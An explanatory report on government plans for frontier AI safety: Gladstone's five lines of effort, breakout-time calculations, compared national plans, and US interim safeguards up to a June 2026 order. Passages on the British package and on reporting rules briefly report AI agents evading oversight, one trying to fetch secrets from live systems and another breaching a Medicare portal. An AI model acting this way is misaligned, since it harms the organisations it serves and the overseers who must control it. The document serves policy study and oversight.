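# Government plans for frontier AI safety: interim safeguards, capacity, research, legislation and international coordination

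## What lines of effort are, and a plan built on five of them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Governments began to plan for it in earnest in 2023, and two worries drive most of that planning. The first is that someone might use a model as a weapon or to help make one, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen. The second is that developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they didn't intend.

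A government that takes either worry seriously needs some protection now, officials who understand the technology, research that nobody has done yet, a law, and agreements with other countries. An agency can sometimes issue a rule in months, while a legislature may need years and a treaty longer still. Planners therefore tend to work on all five at the same time, and some call each area of work a "line of effort".

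### A term from military planning

The phrase "line of effort" comes from the US armed forces, specifically JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for joint planning. In joint doctrine, a line of effort links several tasks and missions by purpose, through cause and effect, to bring about a condition the commander wants. An older concept, the line of operation, connects actions in time and space, such as an advance from one river crossing to the next. Planners use lines of effort when there is no such route to draw on a map. A typical case is rebuilding a country's police force, which involves recruiting, training and equipping officers, handing over districts one at a time, and stopping when the local force can keep order alone.

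A line of effort is a series of tasks, each feeding the next, meant to achieve a goal. Policy documents often use the phrase to mean just a heading, which loses most of its meaning. To prevent the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, officials might survey how laboratories protect them, write a standard from what they find, train inspectors in the standard and then inspect. By contrast, "No foreign state steals a frontier model" is a goal, because it describes the end and names no work. "Security" is a pillar, a topic under which a planner can file almost anything. "Laboratories should hire outside penetration testers" is a recommendation, which a government can adopt while ignoring the others. A line of effort also depends on the planners' view of what causes the problem, which is wrong if officials finish every task and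 the weights still leak.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes military doctrine as official advice, subject to the commander's judgment. A national AI plan has no equivalent commander, because a president can direct agencies but not Congress, and neither can direct a foreign government. The links between civilian lines of effort are therefore weaker than the diagrams suggest.

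### The basic vocabulary

Much of the argument over such plans is about who can make a measure and who can undo it. An executive action is an order, rule or instruction that a government issues without a new act of the legislature. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, for example, required developers to report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. A legislature has to pass a statute, and normally only a legislature can repeal it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created a statutory regime of duties, regulators and penalties, which stands until the EU's legislators change it. Executive action is quicker, but it requires existing legal authority. Biden's reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and could go no further than that law allowed.

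That reporting duty is also an interim safeguard, a measure meant to reduce risk until permanent law is in force. Governments take such measures under powers they already have or by agreement with companies. In such an agreement, a company makes a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law enforces. For example, seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for security risks before release.

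A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it, as Congress arranged for several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Any rule also needs a test for which models it applies to, and the models that meet it are called covered models. The most common test is a compute threshold, which is a set amount of arithmetic used in training, above which the rule applies. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Compute is a useful test because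 a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do.

The remaining terms concern finding out what models do. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests frontier models and advises ministers, usually without powers to regulate. Britain's, founded in 2023, was the first. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by a government or independent body before a model's public release. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Incident reporting is a duty or promise to tell a public body about dangerous failures or misuse within a set time, including those that testing missed. California's 2025 frontier AI law usually gives developers fifteen days.

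### The Gladstone plan

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) applied the military scheme to frontier AI more thoroughly than anyone had before. The US State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a small American company. The document was never government policy, though people have treated it as such because of the commission. A notice on its first page states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

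Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people. These came from the American, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the frontier laboratories themselves, where some of the contacts were informal. The full report runs to about 280 pages. Its aim is narrower than its length suggests: to counter catastrophic risks to national security from weaponised AI and from loss of control. The five lines of effort are these:

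1. The executive branch sets up interim safeguards, among them a body to watch the field, temporary rules for developers and controls on the supply of advanced chips.
2. The government strengthens its own ability to prepare and respond, through training, warning indicators and contingency plans.
3. It pays for technical safety research and turns the results into standards.
4. Congress creates a regulatory agency with power to license AI development, and a regime of civil and criminal liability.
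5. The United States works to write the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify them and a joint regime for the supply chain.

The first line covers the near term, defined as one to three years, and the fourth covers the long term, from four years on. The plan's reason for beginning with the executive branch is that AI moves fast enough for events to overtake ordinary policymaking before it could take effect. Chips and know-how also spread in the meantime, and a government cannot easily call back hardware that has already left the country. The interim measures therefore come first, to give the government time to develop basic oversight, capacity and research. The statutory regime follows, and the United States then extends it abroad.

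The numbering is slightly misleading, though, if read as a sequence. Three of the lines deal with the same safeguards in different legal forms: the first establishes them, the fourth formalises them and the fifth makes them international. The second and third supply the people and knowledge this work requires. Diplomacy also starts before year four, since the fifth line includes near-term work to build consensus about the risks.

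The plan's military vocabulary fits because its lines of effort are linked. The contingency planners in the second line work out how much warning the government would need before a hostile actor had a dangerous system. The regulator in the fourth line then sets its limits to preserve that much warning. If a legislature created the regulator but skipped the planning, the regulator would have no principled way to choose those limits.

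The plan's weak point is its timetable. The interim measures rest on executive authority and must hold for three years before the statute arrives. An American president serves four years, so the measures would usually have to last through a presidential election. Biden's executive order on AI remained in force for less than eleven months after the date on the Gladstone plan.

### Defence in depth

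The plan takes its title from a principle that soldiers, nuclear engineers and computer security specialists use. Under this principle, several overlapping controls guard against the same harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause it. Harris and colleagues justify the expense by arguing that the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible, so they call for a wide margin of safety.

Suppose that three controls protect a dangerous model from theft, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three rely on a single safety test that the developer ran, and that test is wrong, they fail together. The chance of all three failing may then be much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. A drafter therefore has to count the separate ways a plan can catch the problem, which may be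 few even when the plan has many measures. By that standard, chip controls and licensing make a reasonable pair, since a company that lies to the licensing agency still has to get hold of the chips.

### Breakout time

Harris and colleagues compare stricter and looser controls by breakout time, a measure used in nuclear diplomacy for how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. For AI, they define it as the time an actor would take to train a system from scratch that equals the current state of the art, under assumptions vetted by experts. In their example, a regulatory regime aims for a breakout time of 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote.

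A rough calculation shows how such a target turns into a rule. The round figures here are illustrative and do not come from the plan. Breakout time is approximately

T = C / (n × r)

where C is the computation that the training run needs, n is the number of chips the actor has and r is the useful work each chip does per second. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A leading AI chip of early 2024 could sustain perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. One chip would therefore get through some 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, and the actor would need a little over 1,000 chips. To keep breakout time at 18 months or longer, the authorities would have to make sure that nobody outside the regime could assemble a cluster larger than that.

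That is a small cluster by industry standards, which shows how demanding the example is. The formula also shows how a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. If researchers find a method that needs half the computation, C halves, and the same thousand chips reach the goal in nine months. Some readers of the plan raised this problem and added that a legal limit on computation would itself push researchers to use less of it. The plan's answer is that regulators should set their own thresholds and revise them as the technology changes and as contingency planners revise the lead time they need.

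A drafter would have to decide whether to measure against the current state of the art, as the definition does, or against GPT-4, as the example does. The two were close in February 2024, but by late 2026 the state of the art is far beyond GPT-4. A regulator who counted the months to GPT-4 would be guarding against a capability that many developers passed long ago.

### How readers received the plan

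Even readers who thought the plan went too far praised it for being concrete. Much writing on AI risk only calls for safeguards, but the Gladstone plan named the agencies, powers and penalties, which gave critics specific proposals to dispute. Sympathetic readers accepted the structure of tiered licensing, but their most common complaint was that the example compute limits were far too low. Gladstone replied that the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations.

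A second complaint was that the plan's evidence would not persuade an informed sceptic. Its new material came from conversations inside the laboratories, and the most alarming of it consisted of remarks by a handful of people out of more than 200. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the most worried. A count of how many of those asked thought their own laboratory unprepared would have helped, but the plan did not give one. The rest of its evidence was published estimates of catastrophe and the standard theoretical arguments, which anyone following the debate had already weighed. Prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng put the risk of extinction very low, and the plan's answer was that other prominent researchers disagree, which is true but does not show who is right. The complaint seems right, though it matters less for an official who is new to the subject, for whom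 a document commissioned by the State Department may be the first reason to take the arguments seriously.

The objection with the most political weight is that regulation would damage American innovation and hand the lead to China. Harris and colleagues list harm from excessive regulation among the difficulties any plan must face, and the full report gives three replies to the objection. First, the rules would apply to only a few frontier developers, not to most American AI work. Second, where the rules did slow those developers down, the loss would be real but justified, because some of their speed came from pushing the risk of disaster onto everyone else. Third, security requirements would help the United States compete, because a rival that can steal a model's weights doesn't need to catch up on its own.

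The third step is the strongest, but it supports only the security rules, not licensing. The first step depends entirely on where the thresholds are set. Thresholds as low as those in the plan's example would cover models already on the market. Even some sympathisers expected thresholds that low to push development abroad, though more to friendly countries such as Britain than to China.

The same readers found no answer to a more ordinary worry, that governments often regulate badly. Legislators rewrite careful proposals, agencies apply them in ways nobody intended, and the largest companies learn to use the rules against smaller rivals. An advocate of the plan can reply that a flawed regime is still better than none when the harm might be irreversible. That depends on the law Congress would actually pass, which may be very different from the one in the plan.

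## Dividing a national plan into parts and putting them in order

No major government has organised its plan around Gladstone's five lines of effort. Most divide the work by what they want from AI, such as growth or military advantage, and spread the safety tasks across those headings. To compare the plans, a reader has to collect the safety tasks and regroup them.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), better known as America's AI Action Plan, has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Britain has no single plan for frontier AI, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out a package of measures that ministers announced on 12 October 2026. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) covers five domains: computing, data, adoption, skills and the single market.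 The AI Act appears only in the last. China's State Council issued its national plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025, and a national standards committee published the second version of an advisory AI Safety Governance Framework in September. South Korea began with a law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires the government to write a national AI plan every three years.

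In the table, "present" means that a named body has a definite task, "thin" means a narrow task or a stated intention, and "absent" means neither.

| Plan | Interim safeguards | State capacity | Research and standards | Permanent law | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Thin: chip export controls and screening of DNA orders, no rules for developers | Present: model testing, incident response, intelligence on foreign projects | Present: research on interpretability and control, science of evaluation | Absent: agencies are to remove rules | Thin: joint export controls, no shared rules for developers |
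| United Kingdom: package of 12 October 2026 | Thin: testing by agreement with developers | Present: testing, cyber defence, planning for agent incidents | Thin: support for verification, details to follow | Thin: possible changes to a cyber security bill | Thin: an understanding with Washington on access to models |
| European Union: AI Continent Action Plan with the AI Act | Thin: a voluntary code of practice while standards are unfinished | Present: the AI Office, which supervises the largest models | Thin: most of the money is for computing and adoption | Present: the AI Act | Thin: the Act reaches foreign firms that sell in the EU |
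| China: AI Plus with the Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Present: registration of public chatbots under "interim measures" of 2023, aimed mainly at content | Thin: a network of existing institutes | Present: the framework and a programme of technical standards | Thin: an article in the Cybersecurity Law, no general AI law | Present: a global governance plan and a proposed world AI organisation |
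| South Korea: AI Basic Act and the plan it requires | Thin: company promises from the 2024 Seoul summit | Present: an AI safety institute | Present: research at the institute | Present: safety duties above 10^26 FLOP | Thin: cooperation among safety institutes |

The plans differ most on permanent law, where only the EU and South Korea have general AI statutes with duties for the largest models. They differ least on capacity, probably because a government can hire testers without a fight in the legislature. But a plan may assign tasks that have little funding. The American plan gives its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed to include "Super Intelligence"), a part in more than a dozen tasks. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the centre's funding at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British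 counterpart's.

### How America's AI Action Plan is built

Each pillar is divided into policy headings, and each heading has a short rationale and a list of recommended actions, most with a lead agency. Frontier safety tasks are spread across all three pillars rather than grouped in one of their own.

The innovation pillar contains the research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is to run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produced a given output), control and resistance to attack. The infrastructure pillar contains a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, standards for high-security data centres, and changes to the government's playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. The diplomacy pillar contains the export controls and the tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear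 or explosive weapons.

The plan's stated reason for funding interpretability is that commanders can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. This is a sensible way to protect safety research under an administration hostile to regulation, since the armed forces also want the results. But it leaves a gap, because the plan's section on frontier risks covers weapons, cyberattacks and security flaws but assigns nobody to prepare for a system that escapes its developers' control.

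The plan's closest equivalent to an interim safeguard is in biology. Institutions that receive federal research money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and agencies are to enforce this rather than take an institution's word for it. This requires no new statute because the government attaches the condition to funding it already provides. For chips, by contrast, officials are only to "explore" features that would reveal a chip's location.

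On legislation, by contrast, the plan favors less regulation. It counts President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order as progress, tells the budget office to work with agencies on removing rules that hold AI back, and lets agencies limit funding to states whose AI laws would undermine that funding. It also says Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent" laws, but gives no criteria for deciding which laws are prudent.

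### The British package, measure by measure

The October package is a good exercise for a drafter because ministers didn't write it with the five lines in mind. It has eleven items, including those that AI minister Kanishka Narayan added in his speech that day. Muncaster (2026) reported several of these, and who leads them, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

1. Three ministers will lead the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. This belongs to capacity and also to interim safeguards, since it lowers risk now under existing powers. Two pilots have already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.
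2. The security minister will run a cross-government programme against cyberattacks, including those that use AI. This is capacity.
3. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the digital department will work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. This is capacity too.
4. AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The testing builds capacity, and it is an interim safeguard as well, because it is the only outside check in the package on the models themselves.
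5. The government has worked with the White House to keep AISI's access to American models before release. This goes under international agreements, though no treaty is involved.
6. Officials will look at how organisations can identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A reporting duty is permanent law, and the reports would feed the state's capacity to see trouble coming.
7. Ministers will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including agents that evade human oversight. This is permanent law.
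8. The government will support AI verification, the young field of checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. This is research and standards.
9. A National Cyber Action Plan will follow. It fits no line until someone can read what is in it.
10. Narayan told companies to listen to their own scientists and to hold back any system they can't control. This fits no line either. No company promised anything in reply, so it isn't even a voluntary commitment.
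11. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce will lead "wider work". That is coordination, which serves every line and belongs to none.

Of the eight items that fit one of the parts, five belong wholly or partly to capacity. Research and international agreements have one each. The package mostly prepares Britain to withstand attacks and imposes no obligations on developers. Even the cyber bill mainly covers organisations that might be attacked and the IT firms that serve them.

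Items that fit two lines, such as incident reporting, need the most care because one purpose can displace the other. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill, with detailed regulations and a consultation to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an agent's "loss of oversight or control" causes an incident. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His own firm caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but had no incident to report because its defences worked. Omitting near misses makes sense in a cyber bill concerned with disruption, but they are the most useful part for officials who want early warning, and ministers had promised a week earlier to look at them.

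Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both readings could be right if the powers are wide but apply only after something has gone wrong. In that case, AISI would still have no right under the clause to see a model before release.

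### A safety plan of its own, or a part of the growth plan

Four of the five governments in the table put safety inside, or next to, a plan for growth, which can bring safety work money and attention. The European Commission's plan aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for infrastructure such as "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. A safety team attached to a programme of that size can ask for testing facilities while the construction contracts are still being drafted. Officials responsible for growth also have a reason to support safety work. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November 2026 that effective safeguards would give smaller firms the confidence to adopt AI, which the committee thinks could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

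The danger is that governments will keep only the safety measures that help growth. In this plan, the Commission mainly aims to make it easier to comply with the AI Act, particularly for small innovators. Britain had a similar experience with its AI opportunities plan. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness to the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the plan was ambitious about adoption but did little about risk, while the promised AI bill was repeatedly delayed.

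A separate safety plan makes omissions easier to spot and shows who is responsible for them. It also invites the complaint that the government pays too much attention to safety. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the British government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and risked falling behind competitors, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term harms. Two years later, near-term harms include AI agents breaking into companies and a government website during tests, so the distinction between current and speculative risks is much less convincing.

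A reasonable compromise is to publish the two plans together but give the safety tasks separate budgets and named owners. If the plans share one budget, a minister who needs savings will usually find it easier to cut a testing programme than a data centre already promised to a town.

### One coordinating body or several lead departments

The American plan names a lead agency for most actions but puts no single office in charge of frontier safety. This arrangement is quick to set up because the agencies already have the staff, budgets and legal powers. The Commerce Department can change export controls, and the Pentagon can fund research, without waiting for a new institution. But when two agencies disagree, or neither is responsible for a task, only the White House can settle the matter.

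Britain started in much the same way and has been adding AI bodies at the centre of government. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce for the Prime Minister, chaired by Lord Vallance. The AI minister's post then became a Cabinet position. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham added an AI Cabinet Committee and said he would chair it himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes him as saying that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

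A central body can settle disputes and notice when one department is waiting for another, which matters most for tasks that several departments share, such as incident reporting. But it also adds delay and makes the work depend on one person's interest. A committee that the Prime Minister chairs has authority only as long as he attends. The usual solution is to leave the tasks with departments and give the central body only the power to set deadlines and settle disputes. Britain now has a taskforce, a Cabinet-level minister and a Cabinet committee for that purpose, and may need only one or two of them.

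### What each line needs from the others

Until autumn 2026, British ministers described their policy as a sequence. In evidence to a committee, published by UK Parliament, the government put building public-sector capability first, above all at AISI, with quick regulation to follow where things go wrong. Working in this order helps the people who draft the law understand what they are regulating, but it takes longer. If a government needs two years to train good testers and three to pass a law, doing one after the other takes five years, while starting both together takes three.

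Dependencies between lines of work mostly limit when each can finish, and much less when it can start. For example, Parliament could create a regulator now and let it set technical limits later, once the testers know more. A planner has to avoid a line of work that is ready on time but can't work because another is missing.

Testers need a right of access to models. Britain has had testers since 2023, but they have no such right. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the summit the previous November. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from British testers until American testing was done, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Narayan's lobbying restored access within weeks. A statute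 would have dealt with the 2024 problem, since Parliament can make testing a condition of selling in Britain. It would have helped less in 2026, because a company would have had to choose between complying with Trump's request and selling in Britain.

A regulator, in turn, needs testers, because if it can't run its own tests or hire someone to run them, it has to accept the developers' results. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a committee of MPs, worried that British regulators had too little money compared with what large developers could spend. The United States would face this problem if Congress passed a licensing law now, because a testing centre with $10 million a year could not check the work of companies that spend billions on a generation of models.

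Standards depend on research that is still far from complete. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, a copy of a Reuters story, reports that AISI wrote to Burnham in November that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Yet AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Its experts can specify what developers should test and disclose, but not how to keep a much more capable system under control, because nobody has a method for that yet. The EU had a milder form of this problem with its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards bodies missed their deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties that relied on the standards.

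Reporting rules depend on monitoring. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting duty would achieve little unless companies monitor their agents while they run. She cited the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, a breach that took months to come to light. A rule that requires a report within 24 hours is no use if the company takes months to learn of the breach.

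Treaties, finally, need domestic powers. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

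Britain can't currently require frontier developers to meet the second or the third. Its negotiators would therefore be asking other countries for commitments that Britain lacks the legal power to fulfil itself, and any of those countries could point this out.

Domestic safeguards also depend on international coordination, since most frontier developers are American and a British rule binds them only as far as they want British customers. Reporters asked Narayan in October whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with Washington. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he replied that international work mattered, and that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it. His answer seems right for incident reporting and testing, which a country of Britain's size can demand as a condition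 of access to its market. It is less convincing for limits on training, which happens mostly elsewhere.

### The case for leaving legislation out

The American and British defenders of plans without a frontier law give different reasons. The Trump administration's main reason is the race with China, the same objection that Harris and colleagues tried to answer. The Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Regulators can use evaluations to apply existing laws. Testing American models also shows the government what capabilities its adversaries will soon have, which is useful only while America leads.

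British ministers argued against legislating broadly before AI systems were better understood. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in January 2026 that without a shared scientific understanding of these systems, the country would risk "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". The technology changes every few months, so a fixed law might also become outdated before courts had settled what it meant. Meanwhile, cooperation was producing results. Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and was helping laboratories make them safer, according to Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025). The government did legislate where a harm was already clear, for example by creating an offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. Otherwise it relied on what Narayan, quoted in Westminster Brief, called "robust regulation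 at the point of use", which means that existing regulators police the products and nobody licenses the models behind them.

Opening a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and for a bill covering every sector, arguing that public trust, and therefore growth, depends on it (Hansard, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a narrower and stronger case in November (summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether it has met it. Some models cannot be recalled once they have been widely copied. The committee therefore wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator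 separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. It adds that treaty talks must not delay any of this.

Limited knowledge of the risks justifies postponing only some laws. A law that fixes how capable a model may be, or what a developer must do to make it safe, could easily be wrong, and the committee itself lists the lack of agreed risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. But officials don't need to know how dangerous models are before the law creates a right to inspect them and a duty to report incidents, because those measures are how officials would find out. A government that says it needs more evidence before it legislates has, if anything, a stronger reason to pass those two measures first.

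The American argument is harder to answer this way, because it concerns speed and would hold even if the science were settled. It is weaker against inspection and reporting, which take a frontier developer very little time compared with licensing. Someone who opposes these measures because of the race with China would need to show that they noticeably slow the leading companies, and the Action Plan does not estimate that effect.

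## Interim safeguards before there is a law

A government without a frontier AI law can still ask companies for promises, give orders to its own agencies, attach conditions to what it buys, or apply existing laws to AI. American officials have tried all of these since 2023. Their most forceful attempt, in June 2026, prompted a leading developer to switch off its two newest models the same evening it received a letter from them.

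### Routes that need no new statute

The table lists the American routes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Who can use it | Speed | What it can require | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Any official, with companies willing to sign | Days or weeks | Whatever the companies accept | Bad publicity and worse relations with the government |
| Order to agencies | The president | In force on signature, though the work takes months | Anything agencies already have the power and money to do | Nothing, since the order binds only officials |
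| Procurement condition | The budget office and the departments that buy | Weeks for one contract, often years for a general rule | Tests, documents and terms of use from suppliers | Loss of the contract, and sometimes of other business |
| Defense Production Act | The president, usually through the Commerce Department | About three months in 2023–24 | Reports and records, or priority for government orders | For withholding information, up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
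| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | The same day | A licence before one company exports a given item | For wilful breach, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Interim final rule | An agency with a statute behind it | In force on publication, after months of drafting | Duties on everyone the rule covers | The penalties in the statute |

Breaking a voluntary commitment can get a company into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and it could try the same with a safety promise. But the promise has to be specific, because it would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise to test its models "thoroughly".

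An order to agencies affects companies only indirectly, mostly because agencies buy their products. In July 2025, for example, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and gave the budget office 120 days to write the guidance. A safety condition could work the same way, by barring agencies from buying models that CAISI hasn't tested. But a developer that sells mostly to private customers might give up federal contracts rather than submit to testing.

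The government can penalise a developer for refusing its terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models. According to Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5*, defence contractors then had to certify that they would not use Claude. This put Anthropic's sales to many other customers at risk, and the company sued.

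The Defense Production Act is the milder of the existing statutes. Biden's reporting requirement was based on the part that lets the government demand information from industry. The government can't use that part to stop a company from training or releasing anything, and, like most of the Act, it expires unless Congress renews it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes much further. It exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty to invite public comment before making a rule, and it leaves companies few grounds to challenge one in court. Commerce can also privately "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a licence, if officials find that an export may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials send such letters fairly regularly about chips bound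 for China, and that public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for instance, Commerce told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips there, and it issued the public rule in October.

### The first line of the Gladstone plan

The first line of effort in the Gladstone plan would use powers like these for four measures:

- an AI observatory that evaluates threats from advanced AI and shares what it learns across government
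- interim duties for developers, to make them build and deploy advanced systems responsibly
- a task force of agencies that coordinates those duties and checks that developers meet them
- controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, above all on chips

The measures support each other. The observatory alerts the task force to risks, and the task force makes demands of developers in response. The chip controls limit actors on whom the United States cannot impose duties.

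By late 2026 the United States had something resembling three of the four measures. CAISI and the intelligence agencies test models, the White House has a coordinating body called the Super Intelligence Force, and chip export controls have been in place since 2022. Washington has relied on voluntary promises instead of the remaining measure, interim duties for developers, which is central to Gladstone's first line of effort.

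### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department made the most ambitious use of export law on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It was an interim final rule, meaning that the agency put it into force first and took comments afterwards. Such a rule binds companies as fully as any other, but the agency may revise it once the comments are in.

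The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country got a quota of roughly 50,000 leading chips for 2025 to 2027, with more available through companies that accepted security conditions. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer had already published them.

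By the standard of Gladstone's example, the quota was generous. If a country put all 50,000 chips into one cluster, the formula for breakout time gives

T = 2 × 10^25 / (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^6 seconds

or about twelve days to train an equivalent of GPT-4, where Gladstone's example aimed for 18 months. Commerce clearly wasn't trying to keep anyone from GPT-4. It wanted the very largest clusters, and the models that would come out of them, to stay in the United States and close allies.

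Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. Just Security quotes Commerce as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The administration didn't need Congress or even a replacement rule to do this. The four-month grace period, meant to help companies adapt, had also given a new government time to stop the rule before it took full effect. An interim rule that has to survive an election needs its main duties in force well beforehand, so that companies have already paid to comply and have less to gain from repeal.

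### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration mostly removed rules in its first year. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the administration changed direction after Anthropic showed its partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can.

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He called off the ceremony on the day he was due to sign it. *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." Several technology executives had reportedly objected.

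The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. The final order allows up to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

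David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could fit it around their other preparations for a release. He said lawyers had assured him the 30 days were calendar days. Companies now release models every few months, so a 90-day review might have lasted about as long as the time between releases.

The main procedure is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*:

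1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking, with 60 days to do it.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
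4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to keep the model secure and the developer's secrets confidential.
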